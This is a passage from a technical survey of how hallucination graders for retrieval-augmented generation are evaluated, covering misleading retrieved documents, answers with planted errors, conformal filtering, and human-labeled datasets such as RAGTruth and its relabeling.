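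| Model | No documents | Top five search results | Documents linked to the claim | Misleading documents only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 68.6% | 52.6% | 36.0% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 63.1% | 51.9% | 33.4% |

The last column exaggerates the harm. To label the documents, Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4 one document at a time and called the document misleading if GPT-4 then judged the claim wrongly. They did not require GPT-4 to be right without the document, so some of these errors may have occurred because the claims were hard. The last column also covers only the 788 claims that have a misleading document, whereas the first covers all 2,648.

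The search results are a fairer comparison because they were chosen without using the labels. They lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for GPT-4o, 5.9 for Claude and 0.5 for o4-mini. All three models are old, and Reddit is an unusually poor source for checking political claims, so these losses are weak evidence of how much accuracy a current system would lose when searching a company's manuals.

The ceiling does not necessarily apply to these errors, because they come from misreading a document, and a grader that reads the same document more carefully can catch them. In one case, the model treated a misleading post about the start of the COVID pandemic as contradicting a claim about 2010. A careful grader could notice that the post describes a different period and so does not support the model's verdict.

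### Right figures from the wrong document

Businesses often keep many versions of nearly the same document. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) describes a test of this situation that the AI company Seekr published in November 2026. Seekr asked two older open models 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements.

| Documents given to the model | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
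| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct statement only | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Results of a search across all statements (accuracy on answered questions) | 37.1% | 30.4% |

Most of the fall in the last row happened because the search selected the wrong statement. The smaller fall in the middle row happened after retrieval had succeeded. Seekr traced each answer to its source to identify cases where the model relied on a different statement.

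On 80 questions, the middle row shows a net loss of eight correct answers for Llama and four for Qwen. Even if none of Qwen's answers improved, four changes in the same direction would occur by chance one time in eight. The evidence for Llama is stronger, since eight such changes would occur by chance one time in 128.

Suppose an agency spent $45 million in 2024 and $40 million in 2023, and the answer gives $40 million for 2024. The 2023 statement doesn't support this claim because it gives the figure for a different year, and the 2024 statement contradicts it, so a grader that reads both can catch the error. But if the pipeline shortens the claim to "the agency spent $40 million", the 2023 statement supports it. Keeping the year in each claim is an easy way to expose more of these errors.

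Tesseract Academy (2026) checked answers about financial filings by looking for each answer's figure on the page cited as evidence. This caught 57.4% of the labeled errors. Searching the whole filing caught only 3.6%, because a typical filing contains 1,270 distinct numbers and a wrong figure usually appears somewhere in it.

The page check also raises many false alarms, because correct answers often contain calculated figures. Of 638 answers whose figure was missing from the cited evidence, about 45% were wrong. Tesseract Academy tried exempting answers whose figure could be calculated from the cited numbers. This exempted 629 of the 638, and those 629 were wrong more often than the other nine.

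Stronger models make fewer mistakes of this kind. *VELD-QA* (2026) tested models on questions about long documents, with pages supplied as images. When the search had found every page needed, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower with the surrounding pages included than with the right pages alone. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9. In 87% of those Gemini errors, the model cited the correct page but gave the wrong value. A grader could catch such an error by checking the value against the cited page, unless the model had picked another number from that page.

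### Ordinary search results

Most documents in a typical search are neither false nor deliberately confusing. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,891 questions and claims. They supplied between five and 100 retrieved documents from sources such as Wikipedia and a company's help pages, without adding any errors. They then measured three things:

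- how often an answer with documents was at least as good as the model's answer without them
- how often an answer with more documents was at least as good as every answer with fewer
- how little the quality of the answer varied when the documents appeared in a different order

All 11 models scored above 75% on every measure. These scores make the documents look less harmful than they are, because an answer that was already wrong can't get worse. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly from memory, and the documents make one in five of those answers wrong, it still scores 88% on the first measure.

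Cao and colleagues also estimated how much performance the models lost by abandoning good answers as documents were added. If GPT-5 had always kept its best answer so far, its performance would have been up to 8 points higher, and Qwen3-4B's up to 15 points higher. These figures overstate the loss somewhat, because the best answer could be a lucky one from any of the three document orders.

Scores were much lower on customer-support questions that needed long answers. Cao and colleagues attribute this partly to the natural variation in long answers. The scoring may also have contributed. Short answers were marked right or wrong, but long answers were scored by how many two-word sequences from the reference answer they contained, so a harmless change of wording could register as a loss of quality.

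Adding documents also makes the prompt longer, so these results could reflect distraction, length, or both. Hu and colleagues' experiment kept the amount of text roughly constant, so it is better evidence that the content of the documents matters.

### When random documents seemed to help

In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) gave small models a document containing the answer, along with either related documents that lacked it or random Wikipedia documents. With the answer document placed closest to the question in the prompt, Llama 2 7B scored 56.4% without distractors. Adding four related documents lowered the score to 38.0%, while adding four random ones lowered it only to 52.2%. Surprisingly, adding 14 random documents raised it to 58.6%.

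Another small model, MPT, improved from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random documents. But the effect depended on the documents' position. Llama 2's accuracy fell to 34.7% when 18 random documents came between the answer document and the question.

The paper by Cuconasu and colleagues is best known for reporting that random documents can improve accuracy "by up to 35%", which is a relative gain. With four retrieved documents, Llama 2 answered 18.7% of questions correctly. Adding 15 random documents raised this to 25.3%, a gain of 6.6 percentage points. Even text from Reddit and strings of random words helped. Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that extra text may stop the model from concentrating its attention too narrowly, but they did not establish the cause.

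This finding probably has little relevance to current systems, because the models were small and the researchers had compressed them to save memory. Lee and colleagues later found that a random document slightly lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy.

Differences in test design can also produce conflicting results. In *Lost in the Evidence?*, Gabín, Pérez and Parapar (2026) repeated experiments on document order and the amount of retrieved text, though not on random documents specifically. They found that small sets of questions can hide or exaggerate the effects of order. A test with 80 questions, such as Seekr's, is vulnerable to this problem. They also found that the effects of order and quantity depend strongly on the model and the quality of the search. When they re-examined an industry study, they traced discrepancies to its limited range of questions and its reliance on language models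 as graders.

### Requiring support from a relevant passage

A stricter grader would accept a claim only if a relevant passage supports it. This requires relevance labels for the passages. *GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), the source of Selvam and Ghosh's questions, provides them. It contains 2,366 questions and more than 35,000 passages from the web and private document sets. People annotated every passage and prepared a long answer to each question.

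The annotations let a tester distinguish an answer that relies on passages addressing the question from one that repeats accurate but unhelpful text from a passage on the same topic. An ordinary support grader would treat the two alike. The annotations also show when a model should decline to answer, which Sorodoc and colleagues test as well. If none of the passages for a question is relevant, a refusal is correct and any substantive answer fails.

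The RAGChecker figures give a rough idea of how much this rule could help. With it, a grader could catch wrong claims that come from irrelevant passages, as well as those that have no source. For GPT-4 with BM25, the maximum share of wrong claims it could catch would rise from 22% to 33%. Across the eight systems, the maximum would range from 19% to 34%, compared with 8% to 22% without the rule. Most wrong claims would still pass because they come from relevant passages.

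A relevant passage can also be false. Selvam and Ghosh's altered passages answer the questions directly, so a person judging only relevance would have no reason to reject them, and a grader that relied on this judgment would accept the planted error. Relevance marks are also expensive because they must be made separately for each question, since a passage that is relevant to one may be useless for the next. A developer can pay for them in a test, but not for every question that users ask.

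### Reference answers, reliable sources and conflict reports

Other remedies give the grader information that the retrieved passages lack, or change the grader's output. The table compares these remedies and relevance marks on the refund example, where the true period is 30 days.

| Remedy | Both copies retrieved | Only the false copy retrieved | What the developer must supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
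| Relevance marks | Passes both "30 days" and "60 days" | Passes "60 days" | A mark for each passage and question |
| Reference answer | Flags "60 days" | Flags "60 days" | A correct answer to each question |
| Reliability marks | Flags "60 days" if the false copy has a low mark | Same | A mark for each document |
| Conflict reports | Reports a conflict for either answer | Passes "60 days" | No extra labels |

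Reference answers offer the most protection, because the grader no longer depends on the retrieved documents. Ru and colleagues compared their reference-based scores with people's preferences within 280 pairs of answers. The correlation for overall quality was 0.62, compared with 0.70 between two human annotators and 0.48 for the best competing metric. A developer can only write reference answers for known questions, so this method works for tests but not for live use. The grader also penalizes true details that the reference answer omits, unless it has a separate verdict for claims that the reference neither supports nor contradicts.

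Reliability marks are more practical in live use because a developer can assign them before anyone asks a question. A company could mark its current policy as authoritative and its old forum posts as unreliable, then tell the grader to accept support only from authoritative documents. The marks must also record which period or product a document covers, because last year's financial statement, though reliable, is the wrong source for this year's figures.

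Automatic relevance scoring is a poor substitute. Zeng and colleagues tested Corrective RAG, a method that scores the retrieved documents and searches the web when the scores are low. Llama 2 judged 50.6% of the political claims correctly without documents and 37.2% with Corrective RAG. The web search ran in 70.1% of cases and often added more unhelpful text. Llama 2's accuracy was already near chance without documents, so a stronger model might do better, but a relevance score still gives no reason to reject a misleading post on the right topic.

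Conflict reports require no labels, but they can't identify the correct answer. Suppose the search returns both refund policies for 100 customers, and the answering model tells 15 of them "60 days", which is wrong, and the other 85 "30 days", which is right. A grader that flags every conflict flags all 100 answers, so its precision is 15%, the same as the rate at which the answering model adopts the distractor. The more often the model chooses the true document, the more false alarms the grader raises. The report is more useful if it shows both periods and their sources, because a reviewer can then correct the wrong document.

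Developers also disagree about what a system should do after finding a conflict. Zeng and colleagues contrast their benchmark, which requires a definite verdict, with the earlier AVeriTeC, which requires the model to withhold judgment when the evidence conflicts. A test has to specify the expected response, or the scores of cautious and decisive systems cannot be compared.

In an injection test, the tester has the original documents and can grade each answer twice, first against the originals and then against the documents that the answering model read. Suppose 100 answers adopted a planted error, and the grader flags 85 in the first run and 10 in the second. The 15 it missed in the first run are its own failures, because it had accurate documents. The drop of 75 is due to the false documents, and a better grader would not reverse it. The 10 flags in the second run need checking, because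 the grader may have noticed a different error, relied on its memory or misread the documents.

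## Tests that write false claims straight into the answer

When a tester injects a false document, the answering model often doesn't adopt the false claim. A more direct method is to edit the answer and leave the documents unchanged. For example, with the refund policy as the reference passage, the tester changes the correct answer from "within 30 days" to "within 60 days" and gives the grader both versions.

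The edited answer has a known error in a known place, and it shares its passages and nearly all its wording with the original. The grader's catch rate is the share of edited answers it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of originals it flags. However, the tester made the error, and the answering model might never have made one like it.

### Both error rates from the same answers

In *K-FinHallu*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind from Korean financial documents. GPT-4o wrote conversations in which each answer was based on a known passage. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then inserted errors, mostly by changing a few words, such as a number, a qualifier or a financial term. After people reviewed and corrected the results, the test had 404 sound examples and 404 faulty ones.

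Because half the examples are faulty, the formula used earlier for HalluMix also gives the false positive rates here:

| Grader | Accuracy | Catch rate | False positive rate (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.7% | 95.8% | 88% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.2% | 86.4% | 42% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 71.7% | 75.7% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0% | 53.3% | 9% |

A test that counted only the planted errors each model caught would rank Llama-3.1-8B first, although that model flags nearly everything. The other three have almost the same accuracy but would behave very differently in use. If 4% of answers were faulty, about 8% of Llama-3.3-70B's flags would be correct, compared with 19% of Qwen3-8B's. All four are older models, and newer ones may do better.

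The faulty examples include refusals to answer when the passages contained the answer, and replies that missed the point of the question. Neither is an unsupported claim in the sense used here. For another error type, Cho and colleagues swapped the passages and left the answer unchanged.

### Planted errors in legal citations

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in US court filings. Their graders had to find the cited cases themselves, so the task is harder than checking an answer against supplied passages.

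The researchers collected appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021, before lawyers could have used today's language models, and planted errors in 80% of them. Most passages in an altered brief were still sound, so the researchers could cut the briefs into excerpts and select 1,000, half with an error. They also added 300 statements that language models had written about court rulings, and 258 of these statements were false.

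The table gives catch rates for two systems that could search legal databases and the web. GPT-5 ran in a framework the researchers built, while Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, so the comparison is between agent software as well as models.

| Error | Example | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-existent case | A citation to a series of law reports that does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
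| Wrong case name | *Cinel v. Connick* becomes *Boone v. Vinson* | 100% | 83.8% |
| Altered quotation | "carve-outs" becomes "exclusions" | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated ruling | "These rules" becomes "Any private policies" | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page | Page 514 becomes page 511 | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| All errors | | 84.4% | 62.8% |

The low detection rates for wrong pages are partly due to free copies of court opinions, which often lack the official page numbers. Without those numbers, even a better model could not check a cited page.

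GPT-5 caught more errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct, compared with 76.1% for Claude Code. Liu and colleagues report a false positive rate only for 132 sound citations that were missing from CourtListener, a large free database. GPT-5 flagged 25% of these, Claude Code about 11% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 66%. The rate should be lower for sound citations that a grader can easily look up.

The original briefs also contained errors. When the researchers checked GPT-5's apparent false alarms, they found more than ten mistakes by the lawyers, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for "Plyler v. Doe", and corrected the labels. But they checked only GPT-5's flags, so a mistake that only another model flagged still counts as a false alarm for that model.

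### Which edits graders catch

Two experiments tested very different graders with some of the same edits. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 plant one error in each of 239 answers about meetings and quote the transcript line that contradicted it. GPT-5.2 then graded the altered answers from 1 to 5 using a detailed scoring guide, and a score of 3 or lower counted as catching the error.

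The other experiment is a small one from *Stop Treating Your RAG Grounding Score as a Safety Net*, a post on the programming blog CodeCut. It tested LettuceDetect, a small trained grader that marks unsupported phrases, on RAGTruth answers before and after a program changed one number or reversed one statement.

| Edit | GPT-5.2 flagged | LettuceDetect flagged | LettuceDetect flagged before the edit |
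| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong time or order of events | 12 of 12 (100%) | – | – |
| Statement given to the wrong speaker | 93 of 95 (98%) | – | – |
| Reversed claim | 55 of 58 (95%) | 17 of 100 | 13 of 100 |
| Invented detail | 15 of 18 (83%) | – | – |
| Changed number | 44 of 56 (79%) | 48 of 100 | 16 of 100 |

GPT-5.2 caught reversed claims more often than changed numbers, while LettuceDetect did the opposite, so an edit that is easy for one grader to catch may not be easy for another. LettuceDetect would have flagged some of these answers even without the edits (last column). Changing a number added 32 flags per 100 answers, and reversing a statement added four. LettuceDetect flagged 75 of 100 RAGTruth answers that contained models' own errors.

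Some of the reversals may have been poor tests. One changed "you can follow these steps" to "you cannot follow these steps" at the start of instructions for peeling potatoes. The result is nonsense, but it does not reverse any particular fact in the source. If many edits were like this, the grader might do better on an answer that actually reversed a policy.

The GPT-5.2 results can't provide a false positive rate. The same grader had already given all 239 original answers a 4 or 5, so the test excluded any sound answer the grader would have flagged. Khairy and colleagues note that the grader gave all 20 missed edits a 4, and take this as a sign that it detected a loss of quality. However, some of the original answers may already have had a 4.

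A grader can also catch a wrong number without reading any document if the number looks implausible. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) planted wrong figures in financial work that passed between several AI agents, none of which could see the true figures. Llama 3 70B caught 71% of the altered percentages but only 49% of the altered dollar amounts. According to the paper, this is because a large shift in a percentage often looks wrong, while a 12.8% change in a big company's accounts is believable. A test full of implausible numbers would therefore be a poor measure of how well a grader compares an answer with its passages.

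Testers do not always correctly predict which edits will be hard to catch. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), models caught an average of 87.5% of the errors classed as obvious, 76.7% of the moderate ones and 81.6% of the subtle ones. They were much worse at marking the faulty words, with an F1 of 39.5% on the moderate errors. The models may sometimes have caught an error but flagged the wrong part of the answer, although marking too many or too few words also lowers F1.

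### Answers with increasing amounts of error

In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a grader's score falls as errors accumulate in an answer. For each of 100 questions, they wrote five versions of the correct answer, ranging from an accurate paraphrase to one with most of its facts changed. The graders compared each version with the correct answer, not with retrieved passages.

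The main measure was Kendall's tau, which would be −1 if the score fell at every stage. Ragas, which splits answers into claims, reached −0.95 with GPT-4o-mini. Six models that scored each answer as a whole ranged from −0.70 to −0.86. The experiments date from 2025, so the models are old.

The test does not quite support Gharsallah and colleagues' conclusion that pipelines such as Ragas detect factual errors better. A grader does well on it if its score falls in proportion to the number of wrong facts, and a score calculated from separate claims does this almost automatically. The most corrupted answers kept about 20% of their facts, and Ragas gave them an average of about 0.2. A grader that gave the lowest score to any answer with a serious error would do worse on this test, but it might suit a developer who wants to block every such answer. Rank correlations also can't be converted into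 a catch rate or a false positive rate.

### How conformal filtering sets a threshold

Some systems use a grader to delete doubtful claims before the user sees the answer. Conformal filtering does this with a statistical guarantee that, in a chosen share of answers, such as 90%, every remaining claim is true. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this guarantee in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* by writing false claims into answers. They mostly counted a claim as true if the reference text supported it.

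The developer sets the threshold as follows:

1. Collect answers to a sample of questions, split them into claims and label each claim true or false.
2. Have a grader score every claim, with higher scores for better support.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that removes all its false claims. Suppose four claims score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and only the one at 0.60 is false. The filter keeps claims that score above the threshold, so this answer needs a threshold of 0.60. The true claim at 0.30 is lost too.
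4. Sort these thresholds from lowest to highest. With n answers and a tolerated failure rate of α, choose the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 answers and a 90% target, this is the 90th.

The guarantee holds if the new question comes from the same source as the 99 in the sample, because the threshold its answer needs is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined order. That threshold has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the chosen threshold is high enough to remove every false claim.

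This argument holds even if the grader is poor. A poor grader gives some false claims high scores, which raises the threshold and causes the filter to delete more true claims. An answer with no claims left counts as entirely true, so a filter can meet its guarantee by deleting everything.

The terms in the paper differ from those used here, and one of them is easy to misread:

| Term in the paper | Meaning | Equivalent here |
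| --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate | Share of false claims that survive | 1 − catch rate |
| Power | Share of true claims that survive | 1 − false positive rate |
| Empirical factuality | Share of answers whose surviving claims are all true | None |
| Non-empty rate | Share of answers with at least one claim left | None |

### What false claims did to the guarantee

Chen and colleagues replaced 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in their test answers with false ones. They call the false claims "distractors", but they did not change the reference documents. GPT-5-nano wrote each false claim, and a second prompt checked whether a language model might plausibly make it up. If not, GPT-5-nano tried again.

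An example in the instructions changes the designer of the Eiffel Tower from Gustave Eiffel to Stephen Sauvestre, an architect who did work on the tower. Claims like this are hard to dismiss without reading the reference closely. The screening makes the test demanding, and ordinary errors may be easier to catch.

As the share of false claims rose, the share of answers that contained only true claims after filtering fell sharply below the promised rate. This happened with three language models as graders and on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions. On mathematics, the rate fell rapidly when just 10% of the claims were replaced. Setting a very high target brought the rate back up, but the filter then deleted many of the true claims.

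The fall can happen even if the graders caught most of the false claims. Suppose an answer has ten claims and a 90% chance of passing through the filter with no false claim left. If the tester replaces five of the claims with false ones, and the filter removes each with a probability of 95%, the chance drops to 0.90 × 0.95^5, or about 70%. The guarantee breaks here mainly because there are more false claims to catch. The share of false claims that survive the filter is a better measure of the grader.

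A developer who expects more false claims could include them in the sample used to set the threshold. Chen and colleagues tried this with test answers in which 25% of the claims had been replaced. Replacing 10% of the claims in the sample still left the result below the promised rate. Replacing 25% restored that rate but left far more answers empty, especially on mathematics.

In the four-claim example, if the false claim scores 0.90 instead of 0.60, the answer needs a threshold of 0.90 and keeps only one of its three true claims. When many sample answers are like this, the threshold rises above the scores of most true claims in new answers. The guarantee holds again, but users often get no answer. The developer also has to guess the share of false claims in advance, and if the guess is too low, the guarantee still fails.

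The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the labels, which also came from GPT-5-nano. On 200 claims from the biographies, GPT-5-nano agreed with two graduate students 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 73.0% of the time. GPT-5-nano was about as reliable as one person, but a guarantee that 90% of answers contain only true claims is hard to interpret when people disagree on about a quarter of the claims.

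### Traces of the edit

An edit can leave signs that let a grader detect the error without checking the documents. In an example from Gharsallah and colleagues, the first stage of corruption changes the adoption date of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776. The answer still says that Congress had voted for independence "two days earlier, on July 2", so it contradicts itself.

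To avoid this problem, Liu and colleagues changed each altered case name throughout the brief, so a grader couldn't find the error by comparing two mentions. But their made-up citations refer to series of law reports that don't exist, and a model familiar with US law might notice this at once. GPT-5 caught 58.2% of all the errors without search tools. It may have caught some through signs like this and others by remembering well-known cases.

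Traces of editing matter more for a grader that learns from edited answers. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) examined HaluEval, which pairs correct answers with false ones written by a language model. A simple measure of word overlap with the correct answer had an AUROC of 98% on HaluEval, but did no better than guessing on two collections in which models had answered freely. Because the measure uses the correct answer, this does not prove that the false answers look odd by themselves. Hussain and Kantarcioglu are mainly concerned with detectors that read a model's internal activity. These detectors can pick up the same differences in wording when both answers are in the prompt.

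Cho and colleagues used two models to write their test errors so that one model's habits would not dominate, but their training set contains only errors by GPT-4o. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on it matched or beat leading models, and part of that gain could come from learning how GPT-4o writes errors. A higher catch rate on GPT-4o's test errors than on Gemini's would be a sign of this.

Human review removes clumsy edits, but it may not detect subtler differences. Gharsallah and colleagues had two evaluators compare 80 corrupted answers with versions by a human expert, without knowing which was which. In 82.5% of cases, neither version was judged better. The evaluators judged whether the amount of error was right, not whether a model would make such an error, and they agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict.

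### Edited answers compared with injected documents

Editing answers gives a tester much better control over the type of error. A tester who wants 200 wrong numbers and 200 reversed claims can write exactly those, while an answering model that reads a false document may refuse or avoid the point. With enough of each type, the tester can also estimate a catch rate for a different mix of errors:

overall catch rate = sum over types of (share of errors of that type × catch rate for that type)

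For example, if 60% of a system's errors are wrong numbers and 40% are reversed claims, GPT-5.2's rates on the meeting answers give a combined rate of 0.6 × 79% + 0.4 × 95%, or about 85%. Edited answers don't show how often a model makes each error, so the shares have to come from other data. Tests with injected documents can provide them for errors caused by misleading text, and naturally occurring errors can provide them for a system in ordinary use.

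Errors caused by a false document also tend to be more coherent than errors edited into the answer. Suppose a customer bought a subscription on March 1, and the correct answer says that the 30-day refund period ends on March 31. If an editor changes only the number of days, the answer gives a 60-day period that still ends on March 31. A model that had read a false policy with a 60-day period would probably give April 30 as the end date. That answer is harder to catch because the period and the end date agree, so the grader has to check the policy to find the error.

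CodeCut replaced numbers with ones that don't appear in the source, so a grader could catch the errors by searching the source for each number. When retrieval causes an error, the wrong value usually comes from one of the retrieved documents, so a search would not expose it.

A tester can imitate this by taking the false value from a real distractor. In the earlier example of an agency's spending, the tester would replace the 2024 figure in the answer with the 2023 one and give the grader both years' statements. Retrieval could plausibly cause this error, and the tester knows its label from the start.

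## Tests on naturally occurring errors with human labels

A grader that catches errors planted by a tester may not do as well on the mistakes a model makes by itself when it has accurate documents and an ordinary prompt. To find out, testers collect ordinary answers and pay people to mark the unsupported parts.

These tests also have a labeling problem. The annotators of the best-known collection missed a large share of its errors, so a grader loses points when it catches one of them.

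### RAGTruth and its relabeling

For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave 2,965 inputs to six models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and kept all 17,790 responses. The models answered everyday questions from three web passages, described businesses from structured data and customer reviews, or summarized news stories. The researchers wanted ordinary responses because they thought artificial hallucinations could differ substantially from natural ones.

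Two annotators marked the unsupported words in each response, and a third review followed if their marks differed considerably. For example, one model recommended a 3D ultrasound "between 20 and 32 weeks" for the best pictures. The source gives that range for good pictures and 24 to 30 weeks for the best ones, so this counts as a contradiction. Details missing from the source also count as errors, even if they may be true. At least one error appears in 29.1% of the answers to questions, 68.6% of the business descriptions and 43.1% of all responses.

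The annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses, which suggests reliable labels. But two people who overlook the same error also agree.

Later reviewers found many such errors. Yu and colleagues describe RAGTruth++, a relabeling in which two people independently reviewed 408 of the answers and summaries. The number of marked spans (stretches of text) rose from 86 to 865.

Yu and colleagues then relabeled 2,675 responses from all three tasks. A language model audited every response, and two of the researchers reviewed the 1,546 cases where its judgment differed from the original label. They found 3.1 times as many erroneous spans and 1.68 times as many responses containing an error as the original labels had. This implies that the share of responses with an error rose from about 35% to about 59%.

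The response count is the safer of the two measures because people divide errors into spans differently. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compared single annotators with the majority of the other annotators on another collection, Mu-SHROOM. The average F1 was 65% when they counted overlapping characters and 29% when the spans had to match exactly.

Many of the newly marked errors are easy to overlook. About 39% of the new spans generalize beyond the source, 25% contain a mistake in numbers or logic, and 18% present an inference as a fact. For example, a news story reported that an illness affected 100 people, including 95 passengers and five crew, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew".

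The new labels probably still miss some errors, because a mistake that both the original annotators and the auditing model overlooked did not trigger another review. Yu and colleagues spot-checked 70 responses on which the two agreed and found over 98% of the labels correct, so at most one was wrong. With a sample that small, the true share of wrong labels could still be as high as 8%. The reviewers had also developed RT4CHART, one of the graders they later tested with these labels.

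### How missed labels change a grader's score

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers contain an unsupported claim. A grader flags 85% of those 200 and 5% of the other 800, but the annotators marked only 120 of the 200.

| | Complete labels | Incomplete labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers marked unsupported | 200 | 120 |
| Caught | 170 | 102 |
| Apparent false alarms | 40 | 108 |
| Catch rate | 85% | 85% |
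| False positive rate | 5% | 12% |
| Precision | 81% | 49% |

The grader flags the same 210 answers in both columns. With incomplete labels, 68 of its correct flags count as false alarms. If s answers are sound and m contain only errors that the annotators missed, then:

apparent false positive rate = (f × s + c × m) / (s + m)

In this formula, the apparent false positive rate rises with the catch rate c, so a better grader can look worse. If this grader caught every error, its apparent false positive rate would rise from 12.3% to 13.6%. If it missed exactly the errors that the annotators missed, the rate would fall to 4.5%.

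The measured catch rate stays at 85% only because the example assumes that the grader catches marked and unmarked errors equally often. Human labelers probably miss the subtler errors, and a grader may miss them too. If the grader caught 95% of the marked errors and 70% of the unmarked ones, its true catch rate would still be 85%, but the measured rate would be 95%.

With injection, the tester knows about the planted error but not about any other errors in the answer. In Selvam and Ghosh's audit, 22 of the 25 apparent false alarms were unlabeled errors of this kind.

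### Scores on the relabeled answers

Yu and colleagues used both relabeled sets to compare RT4CHART with other graders, including LettuceDetect, SelfCheckGPT, and a commercial grader from Vectara. SelfCheckGPT collects several new answers to the same question from a model and flags the original answer if the new ones do not support it.

The last column below uses the base rate of about 59% on the larger set.

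| Grader | Catch rate, 408 answers | Precision, 408 answers | Catch rate, 2,675 answers | Precision, 2,675 answers | False positive rate, 2,675 answers (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | 72% | 85% | 92% | 78% | 37% |
| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 | 98% | 81% | 99% | 66% | 72% |
| Vectara | 27% | 100% | 61% | 89% | 10% |
| LettuceDetect | 23% | 92% | 55% | 91% | 8% |
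| SelfCheckGPT | 14% | 84% | 17% | 100% | 0% |

RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini has a higher F1 than the other three graders on both sets because it catches far more errors. But on the larger set, it also flags more than a third of the error-free answers. Vectara and SelfCheckGPT return scores, and both used a threshold of 0.5, so a stricter threshold might have narrowed the gap in catch rates.

When GLM-4.7 replaces GPT-4o mini in RT4CHART, F1 rises from 78% to 89% on the small set and falls from 85% to 80% on the large one, which fits Yu and colleagues' description of its performance as broadly stable. But the false positive rate roughly doubles, and a grader that flags 72% of sound answers would be useless for most purposes.

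LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth's original labels, so it may have learned to pass the kinds of error that the annotators missed. In CodeCut's test, it flagged 75 of 100 answers that the original labels marked as containing an error. Here it flagged 55% of the answers that the new labels marked as containing one. The samples differ, but the lower rate here is consistent with this explanation.

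### Scores against the original labels

When RAGTruth appeared, a prompted GPT-4 Turbo caught 97.9% of the faulty responses with a precision of 46.9%. About 35% of the test responses were faulty by the original labels, so it must have also flagged about 59% of those marked sound. Niu and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on part of RAGTruth, and it caught 80.7% of the faulty responses and flagged about 13% of those marked sound. The relabeling weakens what looked like a clear case for training a small grader, because many of GPT-4 Turbo's apparent false alarms may have been correct.

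The same doubt applies to recent results. In the tests by Parchiev and colleagues, which used the original labels, training on RAGTruth greatly improved the small model Qwen3-4B:

| AUROC | Questions | Summaries | Business descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 76.1% | 64.2% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on RAGTruth | 93.5% | 91.8% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, untrained | 88.8% | 82.0% | 86.8% |

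Some of this gain must come from better checking, but some could come from imitating the annotators' omissions. Scoring the same models on the relabeled answers would help separate the two.

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a grader on individual claims. They took 916 RAGTruth responses that another detector had flagged, split them into claims, and had Qwen-2.5-32B estimate the probability that the source supported each one. They could match 6,921 claims to the original annotations, 1,206 of which overlapped a marked error.

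The grader ranked the claims well, with an AUROC of 88.1%. It flagged claims with a support probability below 50% and caught 85.8% of the errors the annotators had marked. But only 40.1% of its flags were correct by the original labels. The other 1,549 flags were on claims the annotators had not marked, and they covered 27% of all unmarked claims.

The threshold explains only part of this low precision. Flagging only claims with a support probability below 10% raised precision to 46.4% but still left 1,098 apparent false alarms. With probabilities this low, either the grader was badly wrong about these claims or the annotators had missed errors. At the original threshold, the grader flagged 1,549 claims that the annotators had not marked as errors. If half of those were real errors, precision at that threshold would be 70%.

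Mulakkayala and colleagues also had three models judge whole responses. Of the 176 responses that annotators had marked as sound, Qwen-2.5-32B accepted 25.6%, Llama-3.1-70B 21.6% and Gemma-2-27B 2.3%. Errors that the annotators missed could account for much of the low acceptance, since Yu and colleagues found errors in about 39% of the responses originally marked sound, and another detector had already flagged these 176. Missed errors probably don't explain Gemma's result, because it flagged over 94% of responses even after the researchers had deleted every doubtful claim.

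When Mulakkayala and colleagues used the claim grader to decide which claims to delete or rewrite, the edits changed 83.5% of the responses marked sound. They say they cannot tell from their data whether these edits removed real errors or damaged good answers.

### TRIVIA+ and the case against injected errors

Chen and colleagues, a group at Amazon whose paper appeared at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026, argue that a test should use only natural errors. They list seven properties of a good collection:

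- errors that models made without being told to
- test labels that people have verified
- long source documents
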